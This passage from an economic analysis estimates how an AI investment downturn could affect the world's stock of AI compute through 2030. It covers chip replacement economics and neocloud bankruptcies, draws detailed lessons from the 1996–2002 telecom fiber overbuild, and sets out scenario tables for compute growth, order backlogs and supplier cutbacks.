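A megawatt of server power can run about 780 H100s, which earn $19 million a year at $2.74 an hour each. Replacing them with new hardware costs about $30 million, so an owner who wants a 12% return over five years needs the new chips to earn $8.3 million a year more than the H100s. On contracts of three to six months, new chips bring in about $40 million a year, $21 million more than the H100s, so replacement is easily profitable as long as those rents last. On a five-year contract at $14 million a year, the new chips would earn less than the H100s do now, so the owner would wait until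 H100 rents had fallen to about 85 cents an hour.

If rents fell 29% a year, they would reach 85 cents in about three and a half years, in the first half of 2030. The same chips would last until early 2034 if power were plentiful. So a power shortage could shorten an H100's life by roughly four years, but it would not shrink the stock, because the replacements provide more than twice the compute.

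A slump would probably make early replacement rarer. With fewer customers, some sites would have spare space and power, so their owners could install new chips while the old ones kept earning revenue. Lower rents for new chips would also make it harder to recover the $30 million. Early replacement therefore makes the most sense when demand is booming and electricity is scarce, which is close to the situation in 2026.

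A data center's building and grid connection keep much of their value when its chips wear out. Re-equipping an existing site costs about $30 billion per gigawatt, compared with $44 billion for a complete new data center, and avoids a wait of about two years.

### Who owns the chips after a bankruptcy

If a neocloud fails, its chips will probably stay where they are and keep running under another owner. *The Second Contract* explains that companies rarely dismantle or move an installed rack. Loan agreements at the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nscale and IREN also forbid them to sell their AI servers in the ordinary course of business, so they can't raise cash by selling racks if they get into trouble. A lender that takes control will usually want to sell the whole site, with its power supply and customers.

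A company that buys a data center out of bankruptcy has a lower cost to recover. At the original price, a gigawatt of data center needs rent of about $11 billion a year to earn 12%. If the buyer gets the hardware for 30% of its original price and pays full price for the building, it needs only about $5.2 billion a year for the same return. Rents could fall by half and the second owner would still earn at least 12%, even though the first owner lost its investment. Bankruptcy can therefore prolong a glut, because the cheap capacity stays on the market and competes with any capacity built with new chips.

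Some compute could go offline during the handover if creditors argued over who controls the machines, or if a landlord or power company cut off a customer that hadn't paid. But the share of the world's compute at risk is small. CoreWeave was running about 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, less than 3% of Europe 2031's estimate for the world, so even if all of it shut down for several months, a forecast for 2030 would barely change.

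Gartner predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, through mergers as well as failures. Dina reports that Gartner blames cost pressure and the lack of a distinctive business model. Four months earlier, in June, Gartner (2026) had predicted that neoclouds would take 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion a year. Both forecasts could come true if a few survivors grew very large, but the autumn credit squeeze makes the June forecast look optimistic.

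Consolidation could change when owners switch chips off. A small owner gains nothing by leaving chips idle because it can't affect market rents, but a company that owned a third of all rental capacity might earn more by switching some of it off to keep prices up. This is unlikely at present because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete hard, and they could use spare chips for their own products.

### Who gains from cheap compute

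Shane Greenstein, a professor at Harvard Business School, doubts that surplus AI data centers would find many other uses. He told Transformer that the centers are poorly suited to storage and general computing, and that companies often build them far from users, where land and power are cheap. If funding for training ran out, some could be stranded. But distance may matter less for AI than for other services. A reader of the article noted that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer. A training site could therefore serve most chatbot users without a noticeable delay, if its network and software suited the work.

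Companies that need compute and have not yet bought it would most clearly benefit. SemiAnalysis expects the return of short-term contracts to help young AI laboratories and companies that build products on AI, which long contracts had shut out. Transformer suggests that investors or AI companies with enough cash to survive a crash could buy compute at a small fraction of its original price and perhaps speed up their research.

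Established AI developers might also fare better than their suppliers. A developer can cancel experiments or postpone a training run within weeks, whereas a cloud company needs years of rent to recover the cost of a data center. Suppose a developer spends $60 on compute, half to serve customers and half on research. If rents halve and the developer also halves its research computing, its bill falls to $22.50, and the cloud company earns far less from the same chips.

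How much of that saving a developer gets depends on its contracts. If the whole $60 were take-or-pay, the developer would still owe all of it after idling its research chips. Anthropic has both take-or-pay and cancellable deals. It is due to pay about $71 billion for compute in the year to September 2027, but 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) reports that its agreement with SpaceX, worth $3.1 billion a month from December, allows cancellation with 90 days' notice after early 2027. Cancelling would cut Anthropic's costs by about $37 billion a year. The same deal supplied almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

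Anthropic may already be using some of this freedom. SemiAnalysis says Anthropic will not renew its contract for a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is offering to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour per chip, 23% below Ornn's price. Anthropic executives told analysts that the wider agreement with SpaceX would not last beyond the middle of 2027, but Musk says Anthropic told him it would very likely stay and wanted much more capacity. Returning the H200s is consistent with either account, since Anthropic might be moving to newer chips.

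However, a developer that cuts research and stops training new models risks losing customers to a rival that continues. Some developers depend on cloud companies for investment as well as chips, so heavy losses at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could leave those developers with less money just as compute became cheap.

Researchers would probably still make considerable use of surplus chips. When demand is weak, an hour of computing costs the chips' owner little more than the electricity, so projects that could not outbid commercial services become affordable. Renting 1,000 H100s for a month costs about $2 million at $2.74 per chip per hour, and $365,000 at 50 cents. Researchers who had lost faith in scaling up current models could use that capacity to test different designs, so research might slow much less than investment.

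## What the telecom fiber overbuild does and does not show

Between 1996 and 2002, American telecom companies laid far more long-distance fiber-optic cable than their customers could use. Investment in telecom then collapsed, but the installed network survived, even where its owners went bankrupt. Carriers took years to put the spare fiber to use, which gave them little reason to build more. People who expect an AI bust often cite this episode, but they tend to treat these three outcomes as one. A similar collapse in AI investment would reduce additions to the compute stock, but not necessarily the stock itself.

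### A race to build on a false figure

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened telephone markets to new competitors. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom that began in 1997 to changes in regulation and technology that also made market forecasts very uncertain and, as it turned out, very inaccurate.

New companies hurried to finish national networks before their rivals did. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms, 2004) counts four nationwide fiber networks in 1990 and ten in 2000. U.S. fiber routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. Twenty long-haul companies eventually served Chicago, up from about five in 1990.

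Many of the builders believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports that a trade association later traced the claim to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, a large carrier, and an April 1998 report from the US Commerce Department. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, as the web spread, but growth then fell back to roughly doubling each year. Within months of the Commerce Department's report, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) pointed out in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that its figure rested on data that ended in 1996.

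The claim was also easy to test. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* calculates that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of the world's 500 million users would have been using about 1.5 million bits per second day and night. Most had modems that could handle only 28,000. The head of Level 3, one of the largest builders, was still citing the rapid doubling to financial analysts in late 2000.

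Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold a year, whereas internet traffic was actually growing about twofold. Builders also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only 10% of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks, according to Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. Corporate data lines used 45% and were growing 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and were growing 10% a year. With internet traffic doubling each year, these rates multiply total demand by 4 over four years, matching Odlyzko's estimate for the period to the end of 2001. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold.

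### How better optics deepened the glut

A long-distance cable contains many strands of glass fiber, which carry data as pulses of light. A carrier can use a strand only after it installs equipment to send and receive the light. The industry calls a strand lit once it has that equipment and dark until then.

During the same four years, carriers increased the miles of fiber in US long-distance cables about fivefold. Demand grew fourfold, so the extra fiber alone would have caused only a mild surplus. But Odlyzko estimates that better optical equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold.

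Most of that improvement came from dense wavelength division multiplexing, which sends many colors of light down one strand, each carrying its own data. Doms writes that a strand could carry only one of these channels before 1996. A leading system carried eight channels and 20 gigabits per second in 1996, and 160 channels and 400 gigabits per second in 2000. This 20-fold increase is well below Odlyzko's 100-fold. Even at the lower figure, potential capacity would have grown 25 times as much as demand, and optics would explain most of the glut.

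A carrier that needed more capacity could add new optical equipment to fiber it already had, so each advance in optics reduced the need for more cables, including those that rivals were still laying.

Estimates of how much fiber was in use around 2002 differ mainly because some count strands and others count the data those strands could carry. The table uses figures from Berkeley Daily Planet (2002), Wired and Laser Focus World.

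| What is counted | Share in use |
|---|---|
| Strands worldwide | Less than 9% |
| Strands between major US and European cities | About 11% |
| Potential capacity into Chicago | 1.3% |
| Potential capacity in Europe | 1.8% |
| Potential capacity of transatlantic cables | 22% |
| Potential capacity of cables within Asia | 4% |

Unused ("dark") fiber alone is weak evidence of waste. Digging a trench and buying the right to cross land cost far more than the glass, so it made sense to lay cables with up to 432 strands and leave most of them dark until traffic grew. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* reports that networks have historically run with 30% to 60% of their fiber lit. According to Light Reading, fiber makers such as Corning argued that the amount of lit fiber was much closer to demand than the total installed.

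Even the lit fiber had plenty of spare capacity. One analyst told Laser Focus World that traffic filled only 5% to 15% of the internet capacity that carriers had fully equipped. Carriers deliberately keep some lines spare for breakdowns and busy hours, but much of the unused capacity came from about 40 companies running parallel networks.

Bandwidth prices also collapsed. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) reports that the research firm TeleGeography found that prices on routes between major American and European cities fell about 70% a year for three years, or about 97% in total. Light Reading gives TeleGeography's figure as 70% over two years, but its example fits the faster decline. The price of a yearly lease between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million in early 2000 to $200,000 two years later, or about 67% a year.

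### Investment collapsed while traffic kept doubling

The next table combines Doms's figures for investment by publicly traded telecom companies with revenue and traffic figures from Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*. Traffic is for US internet backbones in December of each year.

| Year | Investment | US telecom revenue | Terabytes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $47 billion | $190 billion | Unknown |
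| 2000 | $121 billion | $293 billion | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | About $91 billion | $302 billion | 40,000–70,000 |
| 2002 | $49 billion | $294 billion | 80,000–140,000 |
| 2003 | Over $55 billion (estimate) | $300 billion | 140,000–250,000 |

Between 2000 and 2002, traffic roughly quadrupled and revenue was flat, yet investment fell 60%. Carriers had been spending 41% of their revenue on new equipment and networks, a rate they could sustain only if revenue was about to grow very quickly. When it didn't, they went back to spending 17%.

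The weakest carriers ran out of money first. *Financing of Publicly-Traded "New Economy" Firms in the United States* (Antoniewicz, 2001) shows that carriers with low credit ratings raised money at a rate of nearly $45 billion a year in the first half of 2000, up from $4 billion in 1995. Their bond financing dropped 60% in the second half. As a group, they were losing cash even before paying for construction, and Antoniewicz calculated that in the worst case they could use up their remaining cash in about two quarters.

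Stronger carriers then cut back too. In 2000, carriers with investment-grade ratings invested $82 billion and low-rated ones invested $33 billion. The whole industry invested only $49 billion in 2002, so the investment-grade carriers must have cut their investment by at least 40%, even if the low-rated ones invested nothing.

Equipment makers helped finance the boom by lending to their customers. Lucent, the largest of them, had committed $7.2 billion to this financing by March 2000, about 19% of a year's sales, according to CFO. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that Nortel, a Canadian rival, cut its commitments from $4.1 billion at the end of 2000 to $2.8 billion within three months. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, a carrier that went bankrupt. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million.

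The loans stopped when customers most needed them. Winstar, another carrier, owed Lucent $700 million when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Winstar sued for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had caused the bankruptcy by failing to provide $1 billion of promised financing (Treasury & Risk, 2001).

These loans became notorious, but they paid for only a small part of the boom. Antoniewicz found that Lucent had lent about $2 billion of the money it had committed, while the industry was investing more than $100 billion a year. Most outside money came from bonds and banks. Lucent suffered far more from lost orders than from bad loans. Lazonick and March report in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* that its revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006.

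Global Crossing, which had built an international fiber network, was bankrupt by February 2002. WorldCom went bankrupt that July after revealing a large accounting fraud, and Sidak (2003) lists its false traffic reports among the ways it harmed the rest of the industry. Noam (2006) puts the worldwide totals at more than $1 trillion of accumulated debt and $4 trillion of lost share value, and says the industry stabilized in 2004.

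### The network after the bankruptcies

The carrier 360networks' transatlantic cable shows why failed companies' fiber stayed in service. The cable cost $850 million to build but sold for $18 million and cost only $10 million a year to run, so its buyer could make money at prices that had ruined the original owner. Its equipped capacity was nearly three times the average internet traffic across the Atlantic, so the buyer did not need another cable for years.

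Companies did retire some fiber. Operators switched off TAT-8, the first transatlantic fiber cable, in 2002, because a single color of light on the newest cables carried about 18 times as much data as all of TAT-8. Retiring it barely reduced the total transatlantic capacity in use, since TAT-8 supplied about 1/5,000 of it.

It is harder to say how long the surplus lasted. Channel Futures (2001) reports that the research firm TeleChoice predicted carriers could use up the dark fiber between the largest American cities as early as 2004. That prediction was far too optimistic. *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006) reports that prices still barely covered the administrative cost of running a network, although demand for both lit and dark fiber was recovering.

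Simple arithmetic suggests why it took so long. If 1.3% of a route's potential capacity is in use and traffic doubles every year, the route takes a little over six years to fill. The best optical systems could carry four times as much in 2004 as in 2000, so the route would take another two years to fill if carriers installed them.

The spare capacity also did little to speed up demand. Odlyzko tracked traffic on the link between a Swiss academic network and the United States. Traffic grew 88% a year for almost five years, and rose only briefly above that trend when the network tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998.

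### Where AI chips differ from fiber

#### Idle fiber gained capacity and idle chips lose value

Fiber and the ducts that hold it last for decades, much longer than AI chips, though estimates of chip lifespans vary. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, warns that chips may be obsolete in two or three years. The switch-off costs calculated earlier suggest that most chips from 2026 would still be running in 2030 unless the slump is severe.

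A bigger difference is that idle chips become outdated much faster than unused fiber. A strand laid in 1997 and left unused could carry far more data by 2001 because the optical equipment that sends signals through it had improved. A chip's processor stays the same, so if new chips offer 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, a chip left idle for five years would have less than a fifth of the performance per dollar of a new one. An AI glut that lasted as long as the fiber glut would therefore destroy much more of the value of what companies had built.

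#### Companies put the chips to work at once

Around 2002, telecom carriers had left most of their fiber unused, whereas AI companies start using most chips within a few months of delivery. In autumn 2026, customers were using nearly 98% of Oracle's AI chips.

However, the closest AI counterpart to dark fiber is an empty building with a power supply, not a chip, because dark fiber was a cheap reserve for the future. Chips are more like the electronics that light a fiber. Carriers bought those in stages and could easily postpone purchases, since they could add one channel at a time. But computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center, so AI companies have spent most of their money on the part that loses value fastest. A sudden drop in demand would leave them with less unused capacity than the carriers had, but the idle equipment would be more expensive.

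#### The largest buyers have other income

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) contrasts hyperscalers, which have strong balance sheets, with weaker parts of the industry, such as speculative data center projects. Low-rated carriers accounted for 29% of telecom investment in 2000. Neoclouds would account for about 13% of AI investment from 2027 to 2030 if Bloomberg Intelligence's reduced forecast for them and Gartner's global forecast are both right.

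This is less reassuring because the strong carriers also retreated. But those carriers sold long-distance calls and data, and competition was eroding their income from that business. Analysts expected their earnings to fall about 20% in the first half of 2001. Hyperscalers earn much of their money from advertising, software and online shopping, so a drop in the price of compute would not reduce all their income at once. A general recession would put them in a position closer to the carriers'.

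Neoclouds resemble the telecom carriers much more closely. In November 2000, risky telecom bonds yielded about 12 percentage points more than government debt. In December 2026, some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 13 points more than government debt. But CoreWeave's operations bring in cash if equipment purchases are excluded, while the low-rated carriers' operations did not.

Nvidia's support for its customers could also grow larger than Lucent's relative to revenue. Nvidia has an option to cover up to $125 billion of risky AI financing, or about 38% of its annual revenue, estimated by multiplying the $81.6 billion that Wang and Chen report for one quarter of 2026 by four. Lucent's commitments were about 19% of its sales. Nvidia doesn't have to use the option, so its actual exposure may be much smaller.

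#### AI revenue is real, but its growth may be temporary

The telecom industry's figure for traffic growth was false, and outsiders could not easily check it because carriers kept their traffic data private. AI companies' claims about demand have better evidence behind them. Customers' payments appear in company accounts, and rental prices for old chips rose for most of 2026.

Falling prices alone are a limited warning of an overbuild. Storm reports that the cost of a million tokens fell 98% between late 2022 and August 2025, about as much as bandwidth prices fell in three years. But telecom revenue stopped growing, while AI developers' revenue multiplied because use grew faster than prices fell.

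Telecom's experience is more worrying as a lesson about extrapolation. Internet traffic doubled about every 100 days for a while, and the mistake was to assume that this would continue and that the rest of the network would grow with it. Anthropic's revenue grew at almost exactly that rate, about twelvefold, in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Its growth has already slowed to 47% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year. That is still extremely fast, but a company that ordered chips on the assumption of twelvefold growth would soon have too many.

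#### Software plays the part that optics played

Better optics created a sudden surplus by raising the capacity of fiber that was already installed. More efficient models can do the same for installed chips, but new chips can't, because they don't make old ones faster. Li's estimates imply that improvements other than extra chips raised the capacity to run AI agents about 1.8x in a year. By Odlyzko's figures, optics improved about 3.2x a year over the four years from 1997.

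The effect on chip orders could still be large. Suppose companies have twice the compute they need, stop buying chips, and see demand for AI output grow 2x a year. With no gains in efficiency, demand would catch up in one year. If efficiency kept improving 1.8x a year, it would take between six and seven years. With the same efficiency gains but demand growing 3x a year, it would take about 16 months. The length of an AI glut would therefore depend less on its size than on how much faster demand grew than efficiency.

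Demand may respond more to cheap AI than it did to cheap bandwidth. Carriers had to wait for homes and offices to get fast connections, and Odlyzko argues that new technologies took about a decade to spread. People can use AI over the internet connections they already have.

#### Buildings and power are the reusable part

Much of the cost of a fiber network goes to digging and installing ducts, as Transformer points out, and replacing the cable afterwards is fairly cheap. The AI counterpart to the ducts is a building with cooling and a grid connection, which accounts for less than a third of a data center's cost.

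Even the power supply may be only partly reusable. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School says that new power plants and long-distance transmission lines could serve other customers if data centers closed, but much of the local grid equipment would probably be unnecessary. Whoever had paid for that equipment, often other electricity customers, would bear the loss.

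Cheap chips might help new companies less than cheap fiber did after the telecom crash. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues in the same article that a newcomer with three-year-old chips couldn't challenge large technology companies that can afford the latest ones. The economist Carlotta Perez told Transformer that AI data centers resemble expensive steel plants more than railways, because they produce something to sell rather than connecting people to new markets. Both arguments are about who would benefit from surplus compute, but old chips would count toward the world's stock whether a startup or Amazon ran them.

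### Which lessons apply to the stock

The strongest reason to take the fiber bust seriously is how fast investment fell. Financially sound companies cut their spending by at least 40% in two years, even though industry revenue held steady and traffic kept doubling. Hyperscalers have enough cash that lenders can't force them to stop investing, but they could make similar cuts if they decided they had enough capacity, even while AI use was still growing fast.

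The best argument against the comparison is that AI chips were already in use and earning revenue in autumn 2026. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry, such as AI developers that haven't yet gone public and software companies with thin profits. If they are right, investors could lose heavily in those parts while demand for compute keeps growing. They reached this conclusion in May 2026, before the credit squeeze, but the evidence from autumn mostly fits it.

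Business computers may be a better guide than fiber to how a bust would affect the amount of new compute because, like AI chips, they improved quickly and lasted only a few years. Doms's figures show that American businesses spent 23% less on computers during 2001, but because prices fell 21%, the computing power and other capability they bought declined only 3.5%. By the end of 2003, spending was 4% above its level three years earlier, while the capability bought was 66% higher. But thousands of companies bought those computers for ordinary work, so their orders were less likely to fall together than those of a few hyperscalers.

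The stock of AI compute would keep growing at first even in a bust as deep as telecom's. Suppose that spending on AI chips fell as the carriers' spending did, to 25% below its 2026 level in 2027 and 60% below it in 2028, while price-performance improved 1.4x a year. In the earlier worked example, ignoring retirements, the stock would grow from 100 at the end of 2026 to about 157 at the end of 2027 and about 200 at the end of 2028. By that last date, it would reach 283 if spending stayed flat and 484 if spending followed the trend.

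The telecom bankruptcies, bad supplier loans and lost share value matter mostly to investors. Similar losses in AI would reduce additions to the stock of compute only where a failed company would otherwise have bought more chips, or where its lenders became unwilling to finance others. The 360networks cable sold for just over 2% of what it had cost to build, but its capacity stayed the same.

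## What the stock could be in 2030 under different downturns

Spending that stays flat or stays halved is only a rough model of a downturn, because a real one starts in a particular year and may end before 2030. The four scenarios below therefore specify when spending changes. The table gives chip spending in each year as a percentage of its 2026 level.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
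| Slowdown | 140 | 151 | 163 | 176 |
| Halving in 2028 | 140 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Deep cut, then recovery | 140 | 42 | 42 | 100 |
| Telecom-sized collapse | 75 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The slowdown scenario follows Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast that spending will grow about 40% in 2027 and by high single digits in 2028, and assumes 8% a year from then on. In the halving and deep-cut scenarios, spending also rises 40% in 2027, because companies have already started much of that year's building. The telecom-sized collapse scenario repeats the fall in American telecom investment from 2000 to 2002, starting immediately and with no recovery.

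The next table shows the resulting stock. As in the earlier worked example, the stock is indexed to 100 at the end of 2026 (about 55 million H100-equivalents), price-performance improves 1.4x a year, and no chips retire.

| End of year | Stock keeps growing 2.2x | Slowdown | Halving in 2028 | Deep cut, then recovery | Telecom-sized collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 220 | 207 | 207 | 207 | 157 |
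| 2028 | 484 | 369 | 282 | 252 | 200 |
| 2029 | 1,065 | 613 | 387 | 315 | 260 |
| 2030 | 2,343 | 983 | 533 | 524 | 344 |

The stock more than triples in every scenario. If spending halves in 2028, chip suppliers have a very bad year, with additions falling 30%, from 107 to 75. But additions nearly return to their 2027 level in 2029 and reach a record 147 in 2030. The stock still grows by at least a third every year.

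The deep cut produces a 2030 stock of compute within 2% of the halving path's, although buyers spend less in total. If chip spending moves in step with companies' spending on AI infrastructure, which Gartner expects to be nearly $1 trillion in 2026, the halving path costs $3.5 trillion over four years and the deep cut about $3.2 trillion. The stocks end up close because more of the deep cut's spending comes in 2030, when a dollar buys 2.7 times as much compute as in 2027. At the end of 2029, though, the deep cut has 19% less compute than the halving path, so the 2030 totals alone don't show the two lean years before them.

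The date of a downturn matters about as much as its depth. If spending follows the slowdown path until it halves in 2029 rather than 2028, the stock ends at 640 instead of 533. If spending halves in 2030, the stock ends at 784.

Neoclouds can't halve AI investment on their own. They would account for about 13% of it from 2027 to 2030 on the forecasts compared earlier, so even if they stopped buying altogether, everyone else would have to cut spending by 43% for the total to halve. The financially strong telecom carriers cut their spending by at least 40% after 2000, so a cut of about that size is possible, but in autumn 2026 the hyperscalers were promising increases.

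The 2030 figures are also approximate. If price-performance improved 1.3x or 1.49x a year instead of 1.4x, the halving path would end at 457 or 613, respectively. If every chip retired after four years, each scenario's 2030 total would be 100 lower.

### How the choice of baseline changes the loss

Estimating how much a downturn would reduce AI compute requires a forecast without one. Constant growth of 2.2x a year would bring the index to 2,343 in 2030. Europe 2031 forecasts less because it assumes that chip factories can't keep up. Its 2030 figure of 300 GW equals roughly 500 to 800 million H100-equivalents, or 910 to 1,450 on the index. The table below uses 1,200, which is near the middle of that range. Dean's forecast of chip production, extended to 2030, also gives 1,200.

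A third possible baseline is Gartner's spending forecast, which would take the stock to about 970.

| Scenario | Below constant 2.2x growth | Below the supply-limited baseline | Below Gartner's spending path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 58% | 18% | No loss |
| Halving in 2028 | 77% | 56% | 45% |
| Deep cut, then recovery | 78% | 56% | 46% |
| Telecom-sized collapse | 85% | 71% | 65% |

The slowdown produces a large shortfall against the trend but little or none against Gartner's path. The halving leaves the stock 1,810 units below the trend. If the supply-limited baseline is right, factories could not have made 1,143 of those units even with unlimited demand, so the downturn would be responsible for only the other 667, a little over a third of the gap.

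The effect of a slowdown depends on the supply-limited baseline, which is uncertain. If the baseline is 910, the bottom of its range, demand for chips on the slowdown path would exceed what factories could make, so slower spending would not reduce the world's stock of compute in 2030. If the baseline is 1,450, slower spending would reduce the stock by about a third.

The supply-limited baseline is usually better for judging the damage from a downturn, because chips that nobody could have produced shouldn't count as losses. The trend is still useful for showing how wrong a forecast could be if it simply extended past growth. It also deserves some weight as a prediction, since the stock has so far grown faster than Dean's analysis of chip production implied.

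Comparing the scenarios directly with figures in gigawatts would be a mistake, because a gigawatt of newer chips does much more computing than a gigawatt of older ones. If 30 GW at the start of 2026 grows 2.2x during the year, 300 GW in 2030 is about 4.5 times the level at the end of 2026. The halving scenario reaches 5.3 times its starting level, so it would wrongly seem to grow more than a baseline with no downturn.

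A forecast with a low total in gigawatts can also imply fast growth. Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) gives half as much capacity for 2030 as the AI Futures Project does, but that is 66 times its starting figure of 2.3 GW in July 2026. This works out at about 2.5x a year, faster than the growth in any other baseline in gigawatts. The starting figure is far below Europe 2031's 30 GW, so the forecast must define AI capacity much more narrowly.

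### Why a mild fall in demand might not reduce additions

The scenarios describe what buyers actually spend, which can differ from what they want to spend. Additions to the stock equal whichever is smaller, the amount buyers want to install or the amount suppliers can deliver. When buyers want more than suppliers can deliver, a fall in demand shortens the queue of orders before it reduces additions.

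Suppose buyers want 125 units of compute a year and factories can make 100. If demand falls 20%, buyers still want all 100 units, so annual additions to the stock don't change. If it falls 30%, additions drop by only 12.5%. Demand would have to fall 60% before additions halved.

Buyers were clearly waiting for chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November, says demand for chips continues to outstrip supply. *Europe 2031* likewise says the supply chain is running close to its maximum, and concludes that putting more data centers in Europe would change where chips go but not how many exist.

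The length of the queue is much less certain. The investor newsletter LongYield (2026) gave these figures in May:

- Nvidia had a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwell chips, and customers waited 36 to 52 weeks for delivery.
- Customers had reserved all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity until at least the middle of 2027.
- Makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold their output 12 to 15 months ahead.

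If the delivery times are right, Nvidia could have kept shipping at full speed for eight to twelve months with no new orders. If new orders ran 25% below its output, the queue of existing orders would have lasted three to four years. These are upper estimates because they assume nobody cancels duplicate orders.

The size of the backlog suggests a shorter wait than the quoted times. *Slowdown After 2028* puts a Blackwell chip at about 2.5 times the processing power of an H100, so the backlog of 3.6 million chips equals 9 million H100-equivalents, or about three months of the world's 2026 additions. Nvidia supplies only part of those additions, so it would need more than three months to clear its backlog, but probably less than a year. Either the backlog leaves out some buyers or the quoted waiting times are too long.

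Queues for electricity exaggerate demand even more. The Heritage Foundation's *Slowing Data Center Construction Signals the Need for Pro-Growth Reforms* counts about 10,300 power projects, with roughly 1,400 GW of generating capacity, waiting to connect to the US grid at the end of 2024. That is more than the capacity of all existing US power plants, which Dean puts at about 1,280 GW. Developers will never build most of these projects. The IEA likewise says that the number of planned data centers is growing very fast in many places, but that not all of them will go ahead.

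Canceled orders can ease a shortage without adding any chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while factories could have made more of the processors themselves. An AI company that cancels an order when memory is scarce frees that memory for someone else's chips. If power is scarce instead, the canceled chips might have spent months in storage anyway, so the amount of compute in operation barely changes.

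Steady additions are therefore weak evidence of steady demand. If demand weakened, waiting times and the premium for immediate capacity would fall before additions did. Rents for new chips fell in November 2026 while the number of rental deals rose, which fits a shortening queue better than a surplus.

### How chip and memory makers could slow the recovery

Existing orders sustain additions to the stock early in a downturn, but suppliers' reactions can limit them later. Factories take years to plan and build, so when chip and memory makers cancel an expansion, the lost capacity reduces supply only years later, possibly just as buyers return.

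Memory makers went through a downturn in 2022 and 2023. Sales of computers and phones dropped after a surge during the pandemic, leaving memory makers with far too many unsold chips. Revenue at the American company Micron fell by about half, from about $31 billion in its 2022 fiscal year to about $16 billion in the next. In October 2022, the Korean company SK Hynix announced that it would cut its investment for 2023 by more than half. Samsung, the largest memory maker, did not cut production until April 2023.

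Memory prices started to recover in late 2023. By May 2024, SK Hynix had sold all the high-bandwidth memory it could make that year and nearly all it could make in 2025. The cuts probably made this shortage worse, but they weren't its only cause. Demand for AI chips was growing so quickly that memory makers might have fallen behind even if they had kept investing.

For AI chips, the delay would be at least as long. Epoch AI estimates that a chip factory needs about two years to order, install and fully use new equipment, and that a new advanced factory takes four to five years. If suppliers cancelled equipment orders in 2028, output would therefore be lower from about 2030.

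In the deep-cut scenario, spending returns to its 2026 level in 2030, 71% of its 2027 peak. If suppliers kept their 2027 factories in working order, they could meet that demand without the canceled expansion. But they might have trouble restarting, because additions would have to jump from 63 to 210 in a year. If suppliers could only double additions, to 126, the stock would end 2030 at about 440 instead of 524.

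Canceled expansion would matter much more in a strong recovery. Suppose AI improves so much by 2030 that buyers want to spend twice as much as in 2027. With enough factories, the stock would reach about 900 by the end of 2030. If suppliers had added no capacity since 2027 and could make only enough chips to meet 2027's level of spending, the stock would reach about 610. Prices would rise, and the stock would be about a third smaller because of decisions suppliers had made two years earlier.

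An AI slump would hurt chipmakers more than earlier ones did because AI has become so important to their business. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that chips for generative AI will bring in about half of the industry's revenue in 2026, although they will account for fewer than 20 million of the more than a trillion chips sold. Wafer shipments grew only about 5% in 2025, while chip revenue grew 22%. Much of the boom came from higher prices rather than more silicon, so in a slump revenue could fall much further than production.

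If AI companies bought less memory, other customers could make up for some of the lost demand. Deloitte expects sales of computers and smartphones to decline in 2026 because memory has become so expensive. Cheaper memory would help those sales recover and keep memory makers' factories busy. But serving those customers could also delay an AI recovery, since manufacturers would have to switch production back to high-bandwidth memory.

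Advanced processors have fewer alternative customers. Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, argues that buyers outside AI don't want to pay for the most expensive manufacturing technology and that chipmakers may be unable to keep funding it if AI disappoints. His point about who pays for new factories still holds, although the signs of slowing AI he cited in July 2025, such as Microsoft pausing early-stage projects, didn't lead to a slump.

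If investment in better chips largely stopped, price-performance would improve more slowly and there would be fewer chips. If spending halved in 2028 and price-performance then improved only 1.2x a year in 2029 and 2030, the stock would end at about 480 rather than 533. Most of the loss would come after 2030.

### What published low cases assume

Few forecasters have published a downturn scenario for the world's compute stock. The nearest equivalents are a consulting firm's weak-demand scenario, an argument about how long investors wait for results, and an essay about the limits of funding. Only the consulting firm's scenario covers the whole world.

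McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, from 2025, has three scenarios for AI data center capacity between 2025 and 2030.

| Scenario | Capacity added | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated demand | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion |
| Middle case | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion |
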